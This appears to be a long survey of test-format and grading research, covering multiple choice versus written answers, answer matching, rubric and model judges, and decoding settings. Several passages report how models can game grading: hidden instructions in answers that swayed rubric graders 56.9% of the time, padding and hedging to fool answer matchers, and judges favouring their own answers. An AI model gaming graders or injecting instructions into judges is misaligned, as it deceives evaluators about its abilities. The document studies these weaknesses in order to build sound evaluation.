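Researchers usually compare chosen and written answers by giving the same people both kinds of question and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one format predict scores on the other exactly, after a change of scale. Real tests correlate below 1 even when they measure the same thing, because every score contains some noise. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently it would rank the same people if they took another version of it. If the formats correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.72/√(0.85 × 0.70), or 0.93.

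Michael Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis, *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, pooled 56 corrected correlations between scores on the two formats from 29 studies. The correlations varied widely, and much depended on how the researchers had written the questions. When both formats used the same stem, the average correlation was close to 1. It was lower when the stems differed, especially if the constructed-response questions called for essays. Some of the apparent effect of format therefore comes from asking for different things.

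The effect of format may also depend on the subject being tested. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), 199 eighth-grade students took mathematics and verbal comprehension tests with written answers, with ordinary multiple choice, and with a version in which they crossed out wrong options. The format made little difference to what the mathematics tests measured, but the study found weak evidence that the written verbal tests measured something different from the other verbal tests.

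Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared multiple-choice and written answers in two international school surveys, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. Scores on both formats correlated with students' school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed between formats by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. Multiple-choice questions measured average readers more precisely, while written answers were more reliable for very weak and very strong readers.

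Even so, a high correlation between formats can hide a difference between groups. According to the American Educational Research Association's *How Test Format May Influence Gender Achievement Gaps on State Standardized Tests*, male students' average scores, relative to female students', were a third of a grade level higher in US states with all-multiple-choice tests than in states where only half the questions were multiple choice. A shift of that size would barely lower the correlation, but it matters when comparing the groups.

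### Very short answers in medical exams

Medical schools have run some of the closest comparisons, because they can often turn a multiple-choice question into a written one just by deleting the options. Their standard format, the single-best-answer question, describes a patient and asks for something such as the most likely diagnosis, usually with five options. In the very-short-answer version, students read the same description and type a few words.

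Amir Sam of Imperial College London and various co-authors ran several of these studies. In their pilot, *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016), 266 students wrote their answers first and then chose from options. One question described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only 42 students wrote that they would test for ketones, but another 165 picked that test when they saw it in the list.

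A larger study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), tested 1,417 volunteers from 20 UK medical schools on 50 questions. The students first wrote their answers, then answered the same questions by choosing from options. Average scores were 21 percentage points higher with options. On an average question, 42.7% of the students who had written a wrong answer then chose the right one, about twice the 20% expected from blind guessing.

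These students saw every question twice, however, and a second look might help by itself. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (van Wijk, Janse and colleagues, 2023) randomised the order of the two formats for 375 Dutch students in two courses. On the test each student took first, where there was no second look, the average was 57.0% for written answers and 71.2% for multiple choice in one course, and 51.6% and 70.0% in the other. Students who had already seen the options then averaged 72.3% and 58.4% in writing, so in the first course seeing the options earlier was enough to raise written scores to the multiple-choice level.

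The typical Dutch student who wrote first answered about 20% of the questions wrongly in writing but correctly when given options. This is about half the UK figure because it is a share of all questions, while the UK figure is a share of wrong written answers. The Dutch students wrote wrong answers to 43% of the questions in one course and 48% in the other, so they chose correctly after roughly 45% of their wrong written answers, much as in the UK.

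Both of those studies used practice tests, but Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, put trial questions into a real US exam in internal medicine. Each student got two multiple-choice and two short-answer questions, assigned at random, and never saw the same question twice. On the 71 questions that the researchers scored, students averaged 80% when they chose from options and 65% when they wrote their own answers. Blind guessing explains little of this difference, because only 1% of students, on average, picked the least popular wrong option. More would have picked it if many had been guessing blindly.

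Some of the difference may come from unclear questions. Mee and colleagues started with 100 questions, but a panel of physicians rejected 29 as too ambiguous without options. If a question asks for the best next step in diagnosis and lists five laboratory tests, students can see from the list what kind of step to name. Without the list, many answers may be defensible. One question the panel kept, whose answer was "No further testing is indicated", became very hard without options, probably because students assumed they had to name a test. However, 13 of the 71 remaining questions were easier without options. Mee and colleagues found no clear evidence for the common explanation that such questions have a particularly tempting distractor.

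A recent meta-analysis adds little certainty about the size of the gap. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled scores from six groups of students in three studies. The difference became statistically significant only when they dropped one study, in which students did better on the written questions.

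### Equal ranking, different pass rates

A correlation near 1 and a gap of 21 points are compatible. Suppose six students answer the same questions in both formats, with these invented scores:

| Student | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 70% |
| Ben | 78% | 61% |
| Cara | 72% | 49% |
| Dev | 66% | 46% |
| Eli | 62% | 38% |
| Fay | 50% | 24% |

The students rank in the same order on both tests, and the correlation is 0.99. But if the pass mark is 60%, five students pass the multiple-choice test and only two pass the written one. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because its formula subtracts each test's average from the scores and divides by their spread. Lowering every score on one test by 21 points would therefore leave the correlation unchanged.

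A university with two places to fill would admit Ana and Ben on either test. But a licensing body, which has to decide whether each candidate knows enough to practise, would decide differently about Cara, Dev and Eli depending on the format.

Setting a separate pass mark for each format can reduce the problem. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022), in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs)*, asked 23 medical teachers to do this for the 50 questions from the UK study. They used the Angoff method, in which judges estimate the share of borderline candidates who would get each question right, and the pass mark is the average of the estimates. Teachers who could see the correct answers typically set the mark about 14 points lower for the written test, while those without the answers set similar marks for both formats, apparently without noticing how much harder the written questions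 were.

Even the 14-point reduction in the pass mark is smaller than the 21-point drop in students' scores. If candidates in a real exam performed like the volunteers, more would fail the written version than the multiple-choice one.

### Information per minute

Written answers also take longer, so a fair comparison has to allow for time. In item response theory, an item's information measures how much it adds to the precision of a test-taker's estimated ability. Information sums across items. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total, so four times as much information halves the error. Dividing the total by the testing time allows quick and slow questions to be compared.

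*On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993; journal version 1994) applied this theory to Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and US history, which high-school students take for college credit. Each exam has a multiple-choice part and a longer written part. The written part added little information to the multiple-choice part. The researchers estimated that a 75-minute multiple-choice test was as reliable as a 185-minute test of written questions. Multiple-choice scores correlated better with the written answers than the written answers did with one another. Students could choose some of their written questions, and knowing which ones they chose was almost as informative as grading their answers.

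These results apply to long answers. In the exam that Mee and colleagues studied, a very short answer took 105 seconds on average and a multiple-choice answer 83, so about 27% more multiple-choice questions would fit into the same time. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what the extra questions would do. If a test has reliability *r*, a similar test *n* times as long has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

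In the UK study, reliability was 0.69 for multiple choice and 0.73 for written answers. With 27% more questions, the multiple-choice figure rises to 0.74, so the two formats are about equally reliable per minute. The same adjustment raises the Dutch multiple-choice figures from 0.57 to 0.63 in one course and from 0.83 to 0.86 in the other. The written tests, at 0.74 and 0.87, are still clearly more reliable in the first course but barely so in the second.

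Mee and colleagues suggest that any advantage of questions that require a written answer may come from their difficulty. A question is most informative when a test-taker has about a 50% chance of getting it right, and removing the options moves many easy questions closer to that level. Harder multiple-choice questions might have the same effect.

Very short answers also seem to predict wider academic success slightly better than multiple choice does. *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026) analysed six real exams that mixed the two formats. In the first-year course, written scores accounted for 61–67% of the variation in students' grade averages, compared with 44–58% for multiple choice. But the averages appear to include grades from the same exams, which would account for part of the relationship. The researchers also did not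 adjust for the extra time that written answers take.

### Many quick questions or a few long tasks

An essay or a laboratory experiment lets an examiner observe a skill directly, but an exam has room for only a few such tasks. A student may be lucky with the topic or the grader, and with few tasks there is little chance for luck to average out. A simple model separates these sources of error:

reliability = *P* / (*P* + *T*/*n* + *G*/(*ng*))

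*P* is the variance in ability between people, *T* is the variance due to how well a task suits a person, and *G* is the variance due to graders. Each of the *n* tasks has *g* graders who work independently.

Suppose *P* is 1, *T* is 2 and *G* is 1 (invented values). Two essays with one grader each have a reliability of 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.40. Adding a second grader for each essay raises the reliability only to 0.44, because the topics are the same. Using four essays with one grader each takes the same amount of grading but raises the reliability to 0.57. Now suppose 60 multiple-choice questions take the same time as two essays. Even if each question has a *T* of 8, their reliability is 1/(1 + 8/60), or 0.88, with no grader error.

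Graders can agree closely on answers of a few words. In the study by Mee and colleagues, pairs of graders agreed on 98% of responses, though physicians had first removed the ambiguous questions and written detailed rules. Longer and freer answers leave more room for the disagreement that troubled Kelly.

Combining the formats is another way to reduce disagreement. *The generated response option item* (Cook and Clauser, 2015) presents a design in which a test-taker types some text and then chooses from stored answers that match it. Typing "guinea" in a geography test brings up Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea. The test-taker has to think of something to type, and software can grade the choice without error, but the list can still help someone who remembers only part of the name.

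Long tasks are hardest to justify when they serve only to improve a general score. *Improving the Information Value of Performance Items in Large Scale Assessments* (1997) questions their value in the US national assessment of school achievement, whose designers had spent heavily on long written questions without clear evidence that these added enough information to justify the cost. But judging a long task by how much it improves a general score treats anything specific to that task as noise. If a test is meant to show that a student can plan and write a history essay, the skills specific to essay writing are part of what it should measure. A multiple-choice score may predict who will write well, but assessors need an essay to observe the writing directly.

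### Why the correlation may not carry over

Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation*, asks what would justify treating choosing an answer and writing one as measures of the same trait. High agreement between the two scores is only part of the evidence. Both scores should also be distinct from measures of other traits and relate similarly to outside measures such as later performance.

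People's scores on the two formats probably agree in large part because of how people learn. A medical student who attends lectures, reads and treats patients gets better at both recognising and recalling a diagnosis, so students who do more of this tend to score higher on both formats. The formats themselves don't guarantee this agreement, and it could weaken even in people. Sam, Hameed and colleagues warn that students who practise on large numbers of past questions can become good at choosing answers without understanding the subject in depth.

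Language models learn differently from people, and their scores on the two formats can move in opposite directions. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score when answer options were given but raised it when they were not. An evaluator who wants to substitute one format for the other therefore has to measure how well the two agree for language models, using the same question stems, and compare score levels as well as rankings.

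## Grading written answers, short and long

Comparing multiple-choice answers with written ones requires a way to grade the writing, which is harder for some questions than others. "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" has one correct answer that can be worded in many ways, such as "nitrogen", "N₂" and "mostly nitrogen, with about a fifth oxygen". The grader only has to recognise that these give the same answer. Good answers to "Why does carbon dioxide affect the climate when air contains so little of it?" may make different points, so the grader also has to decide which points matter.

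Evaluators mainly use six methods:

| Method | What the grader does | When it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Software compares the answer with a stored string | The answer paraphrases the reference | Right answers turn up among those marked wrong |
| Symbolic check | Software tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal | The answer contains words, units or unusual notation | Errors cluster in answers that the software can't parse |
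| Answer matching | A model compares the answer with a reference answer | The question has several right answers, or the answer is vague | Right answers that differ from the reference lose credit, or lists of guesses earn it |
| Rubric | A person or model checks a list of criteria | The answer is good in a way nobody foresaw, or contains a serious error that no criterion covers | An expert's overall verdict differs from the total |
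| Model judge without a reference | A model decides from its own knowledge whether the answer is right | The judge couldn't have answered the question itself | Wrong answers turn up among those marked right |
| Human grader | A person reads and marks the answer | The standard is unclear | A second grader gives a different mark |

### Matching short answers to a reference

Exact match and symbolic checks take little compute and always grade the same answer the same way. Most of their errors are correct answers marked wrong, as with the rule-based graders in the studies by Raman and colleagues and by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Adding rules helps in mathematics, but nobody can list every wording of a correct answer in ordinary language.

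Answer matching uses a language model to grade written answers. The model under test sees the question without options and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, reads the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Chandak and colleagues told their matchers not to assess whether the answer was correct. A matcher should accept any answer with at least as much information as the reference, so it should accept "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers have to agree to within 1%.

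#### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

To test a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with the truth, answer by answer. Raw agreement can mislead. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² and *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

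*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two sets of verdicts agree, *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and *p* and *q* are the shares that each marks correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the grader that marks everything correct, *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

Suppose instead that 60% of answers are correct, the grader marks 60% correct, and its marks match the truth on 80% of answers. Then *P*ₑ is 0.52 and π is 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, uses *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) for *P*ₑ and also gives 0.58. But if 50% of answers are correct and the grader marks 70% correct, with agreement still at 80%, π stays at 0.58 while kappa rises to 0.60. Chandak and colleagues chose π because kappa can be higher when a grader is too lenient or too strict overall.

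#### Results on mathematics

The first test used questions from the hardest level of MATH, where software can determine whether an answer is correct. The researchers compared several ways of deciding which questions Qwen2.5-7B got right.

| Response and grader | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Written answer, matched to the reference by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
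| Written answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification, in which the model says whether each option is true | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring, which takes the option with the highest probability as a continuation | 0.07 |

A small model with the answer key was therefore a much better grader than a model about 400 times its size without one. An accurate average is also not enough to show that a grader is reliable. Verification put the evaluated model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often gave credit on the wrong questions.

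The methods in the last three rows are at a disadvantage. Matchers and judges graded the same text as the software that determined which answers were correct, while the other methods needed a new response to each question, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between attempts. But variation alone should produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

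A reference answer helps because checking an answer without one can be nearly as hard as finding it. When Chandak and colleagues had models verify options one at a time, their accuracy was close to what they achieved by writing answers. Checking without a reference can be easier when a question has many right answers. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, finding the loop is easier than comparing the drawing with every acceptable network.

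#### The human-grading study

Software can't verify answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers graded about 800 written responses per benchmark by hand. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers first used DeepSeek-V3 to narrow 12,000 questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without the options. They then sampled 800 of these across subjects and gave 200 to each of four models. For GPQA Diamond, all four models answered every question.

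The graders compared each response with the reference, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The analysis kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders judged to meet both criteria.

On these questions, Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger matchers fell within the range of human agreement. Model judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. The human graders also worked from the reference, so the study shows that matchers apply a reference much as people do, but it can't reveal mistakes in the references.

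Replacing multiple choice with answer matching also changed the rankings. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Using a different matcher produced no significant changes in rank, so the change in format seems to have caused these shifts.

Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points across models. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and the best scored about 60%. Blind guessing among four options would raise a score from 60% to 70%, so it would explain about half of a 20-point drop.

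Averaged over 17 models, a full evaluation with answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 did the matching, and less when Llama-4 Scout did. Most of the cost comes from running the models under test, which wrote longer responses when they saw options. In one example, Gemma-3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K for a sample of nitrogen, then added a step to look for the closest option. Both its written answer and its choice were wrong, since the total change was zero.

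#### Limits of answer matching

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. The first round of filtering kept 46% of MMLU-Pro, and the second kept 62% of a sample of those questions. This suggests only about 28% of the benchmark is usable without options, although the first filter was deliberately strict. GPQA Diamond lost 36% of its questions. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions lean towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers, and far fewer cover law, history or psychology. The near-human agreement therefore applies to the questions whose answers are easiest to match.

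Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could game the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that padding, hedging and self-contradiction usually lowered scores, and that right-or-wrong grading was harder to game than partial credit. One small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, gave scores that were far too high. The researchers used fixed prompts, so a model trained to maximise a matcher's score might find tactics that work better.

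### Grading long answers with a rubric

A single reference answer is less useful when good answers can differ in content. Counting shared words is especially poor. In a review, Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites a study of legal summaries in which scores from ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21. A rubric instead lists what a good answer should contain. Evaluators typically use one as follows:

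1. An expert writes the criteria for a question, or reviews criteria that a model has drawn from a reference answer.
2. The expert gives each criterion a weight.
3. A person or a model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, ideally quoting the passage that shows it.
4. Software adds up the weights, because models make arithmetic mistakes.
5. Experts grade a sample of the responses independently, and the evaluator measures how well the first set of verdicts agrees with theirs.

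The example below uses the scoring scheme from *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Critical points have a weight of 3, moderate points 2 and minor points 1. A response earns full, half or no credit for each point. The question is why carbon dioxide affects the climate when air contains so little of it, and the invented response is: "Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, which let heat escape to space. Carbon dioxide traps some of that heat, even though it's only 4% of the air."

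| Criterion | Weight | Credit | Points | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation from Earth's surface | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let this radiation through | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Human activity has raised the amount of carbon dioxide by about half | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04% of the air | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

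The response earns 4.5 of 9 points, for a coverage score of 0.50. Yu and colleagues calculate a separate conflict score by dividing the weight of the contradicted points by the total weight, which here gives 1/9, or 0.11. One borderline decision can change the coverage score a lot. If a grader accepted "traps some of that heat" as a full explanation, the score would rise to 0.67.

Simpler verdicts reduce such disagreements. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found that a model agreed well with experts on two-way marks for short science answers, but less well as the rubric made finer distinctions. Nagl points out, however, that coarse marks raise agreement partly by discarding information. A yes-or-no version of the first criterion would have to treat "traps some of that heat" as either a complete explanation or no explanation.

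#### How well models apply rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade responses in 5,000 medical conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Some are negative, and a response loses points if it meets them. A model judge, GPT-4.1, checks one criterion at a time without access to its weight.

To validate the judge, HealthBench's developers compared its verdicts with 60,896 physician judgments. They used macro-F1, which treats "met" and "not met" as equally important. The F1 score for one verdict is

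F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of times both graders gave that verdict, *FP* the number of times only the model did, and *FN* the number of times only the physician did. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two verdicts. This matters because physicians marked 77% of cases as met. A judge that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

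GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it reran the test on a sample. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among physicians. The model was therefore about as good as another physician, but neither was very reliable. The test also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, while most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation.

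In one study of school essays, trained human raters agreed with each other more closely than a model agreed with their final scores. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score 500 narratives from each of three school grades on a scale from 0 to 4. Two human raters gave the same score 91.4% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.94 to 0.96. With a rubric and plain examples in the prompt, the model's kappa against the final human scores was 0.69 to 0.71. It rose to 0.81 to 0.89 when the prompt included a definition of the skill, an explanation of what counted as evidence and an analysed example at every score. Even then, the model matched the human score exactly only 60% to 79% of the time.

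Asking for step-by-step reasoning without this guidance gave the worst results, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.55. The model gave a score of 2 to about 59% of essays, while people gave it to 20%. Comparing the two score distributions shows this overuse of the middle of the scale, which an average score could hide.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) examined which part of a rubric matters most. Six model configurations graded answers to Taiwanese exam questions, and Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Lin measured agreement as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

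This result supports using references to grade more than short facts, but it provides little evidence about essays. Most of the 12 questions had a definite official answer, and the six writers' essays all got nearly the same score however much guidance the graders had. Also, no human marked the answers, so Lin's judges could have agreed on the wrong scores.

#### What a rubric can miss

An answer can get a high total score even when an expert would fail it. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge graded three model-written legal judgments, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model judge gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric can cap the total after such an error, but only if its author anticipates the error and the grader notices it.

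Rubrics can also be worse than direct comparison at putting answers in order. In JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three quality levels. Their verdicts correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. A GPT-5.4 judge also did better with pairs, though its correlations were only 0.38 for pairs and 0.20 for rubrics. Real answers may be harder to rank, because one answer can be better on one issue and worse on another. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best answer is good enough.

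### Length, style and self-preference

Model judges may respond to features unrelated to the skill being tested. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, though older judges often did. But padding the better answer with filler biased all five. They seem to penalise padding, whereas earlier studies found a preference for long answers. The penalty may be partly deserved, since both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, an advantage that filler could have removed.

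Formatting also affects grading. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred answers with headings, lists and similar formatting in 73% to 97% of comparisons. Two human judges did so in 57%, though they judged only 30 pairs.

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the grader favors length. Lin found that longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and the two models had almost the same average score. The longer answers probably scored higher because they covered more of the required points. To test for a length effect, an evaluator can add filler to an answer and grade it again.

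Self-preference is harder to detect, because a judge's own answers may really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks where software could check the answers. They measured how often a judge passed a criterion that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

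On a coding benchmark, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio comes from a small number of errors. HealthBench has no software check, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models instead. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Some models graded themselves more strictly than they graded others. In a separate test on instructions that software could check, a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

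Lin and Chandak and colleagues found no self-preference when graders had a reference answer, though Lin tested only two model families and could not rule out the bias in general. In the coding evaluation, the criteria were objective, but the judges had to work out whether a program would pass each test. A model that made a mistake when writing the program may well repeat it when checking. A reference answer leaves the judge less to work out, which could explain the difference.

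Test-takers can also manipulate judges. In one study that Nagl cites, researchers hid instructions in answers to sway rubric-based graders, and on average 56.9% of these attempts worked.

### When experts disagree

All these comparisons treat human verdicts as the standard, but the experts often disagree with each other. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points.

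Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders may not help much. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them graded. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance, including how a physician happened to judge it that day. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing details should help only a little, because missing information and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

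Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to tell whether a model grades as well as an expert. On a set of legal research questions, model judges agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. Nagl notes that this doesn't show the models are better than attorneys, because a majority verdict is less noisy than a single attorney's.

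*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a closer comparison. Three senior physicians grade the same responses without seeing one another's verdicts. The researchers compare each physician's verdict with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. This gives a range of human performance, measured against a standard similar to the one used for the model.

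Agreement among model judges can't replace such a study. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but did not make them agree more with people.

### Replacing multiple choice or repairing it

Chandak and colleagues want benchmarks to move from multiple choice to answer matching. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber would use multiple choice less but improve its options and scoring. Both groups accept that the options can give away the answer and that choosing an answer is a different task from writing one.

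The low agreement between multiple-choice and written answers on MATH shows that multiple choice is a poor guide to which answers a model can write, but it doesn't settle which format to use. Repairing the questions is unlikely to make multiple choice a better guide. Better distractors can stop a model from answering without the question, but the right answer is still there for it to recognise or work backwards from. Matched written answers are better evidence for the claim that a model can produce facts when asked, while multiple choice suits the claim that it can pick the best of several search results, because choosing is the task itself.

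A more substantial disagreement is over how far evaluators can trust automatic grading. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber object that ratings of open-ended responses are hard to scale and easy to game. Chandak and colleagues have largely answered the objection about scale for short-answer questions with a single correct answer, but gaming remains an open problem for models trained against a matcher. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only when another model grades it. The objection is stronger for long answers, because model judges differ from trained essay raters and hidden instructions have influenced their grades.

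The two sides also disagree about where question writers should put their effort. Chandak and colleagues expect that writing specific questions with one indisputable answer will be easier than writing better distractors. That is plausible for facts and calculations, but in the subjects that lost the most questions in their filtering, such as law and history, the task is often to choose the best of several defensible answers. A benchmark limited to indisputable answers would leave out much of what experts in those fields do. Multiple-choice options keep such questions easy to grade. Written answers would usually require a rubric, and for one set of Chinese legal tasks in Nagl's review, each item and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

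## How decoding settings change the text that is graded

Answer matching, rubrics and model judges are all used to grade finished text, which depends on both the model's probabilities and the decoding rule. Two evaluators can therefore get different scores with the same model, question and grader if they use different decoding rules.

### The main decoding rules

Suppose a model answers the question about air without seeing any options, and its possible one-token answers are "oxygen" with probability 0.5, "nitrogen" with 0.3 and "argon" with 0.2 (invented values). Greedy decoding always picks "oxygen", the most probable token.

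Temperature is a number *T* by which software divides every logit before applying softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares the three probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38. Low temperatures shift probability towards the most likely answer and high temperatures make the probabilities more equal, but the ranking of the answers never changes. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

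Two other rules, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. This set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when many words would fit, whereas top-k always keeps the same number. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as nucleus sampling.

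| Rule | Oxygen | Nitrogen (correct) | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 1 with *k* = 2 or *p* = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

Evaluators often combine temperature with top-p, and the order in which the software applies them changes the probabilities. With a temperature of 2 and a *p* of 0.75, software that truncates first removes argon before the temperature has any effect, and nitrogen ends up with a probability of 0.44. If the software applies the temperature first, oxygen and nitrogen together have a probability of only 0.74, so argon stays in and nitrogen has 0.32. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that the widely used programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang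 apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first.

Beam search looks for a text that is probable as a whole. It keeps the *b* most probable partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the best *b* of the results, and repeats. Suppose a model starts its answer with "mostly" with probability 0.6 or "nitrogen" with probability 0.4. The most probable word after "mostly" is "oxygen" (0.5), and the most probable after "nitrogen" is "gas" (0.9). Greedy decoding picks "mostly" first and writes "mostly oxygen", which has a probability of 0.30. Beam search with *b* = 2 keeps both first words and finds "nitrogen gas", which has a probability of 0.36.

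### One set of probabilities, several scores

With the three one-token answers above, an evaluator can give the model almost any score without changing its probabilities.

| What the evaluator scores | Score | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0% | Typical behaviour for people who also decode greedily |
| One sample at temperature 1, on average | 30% | Typical behaviour at temperature 1 |
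| At least one right answer in ten samples | 97% | Reachable behaviour |
| The most common answer among many samples | Tends to 0% | Consistent behaviour: the answer the model settles on |
| Ten right answers out of ten | 0.0006% | Consistent behaviour: being right every time |

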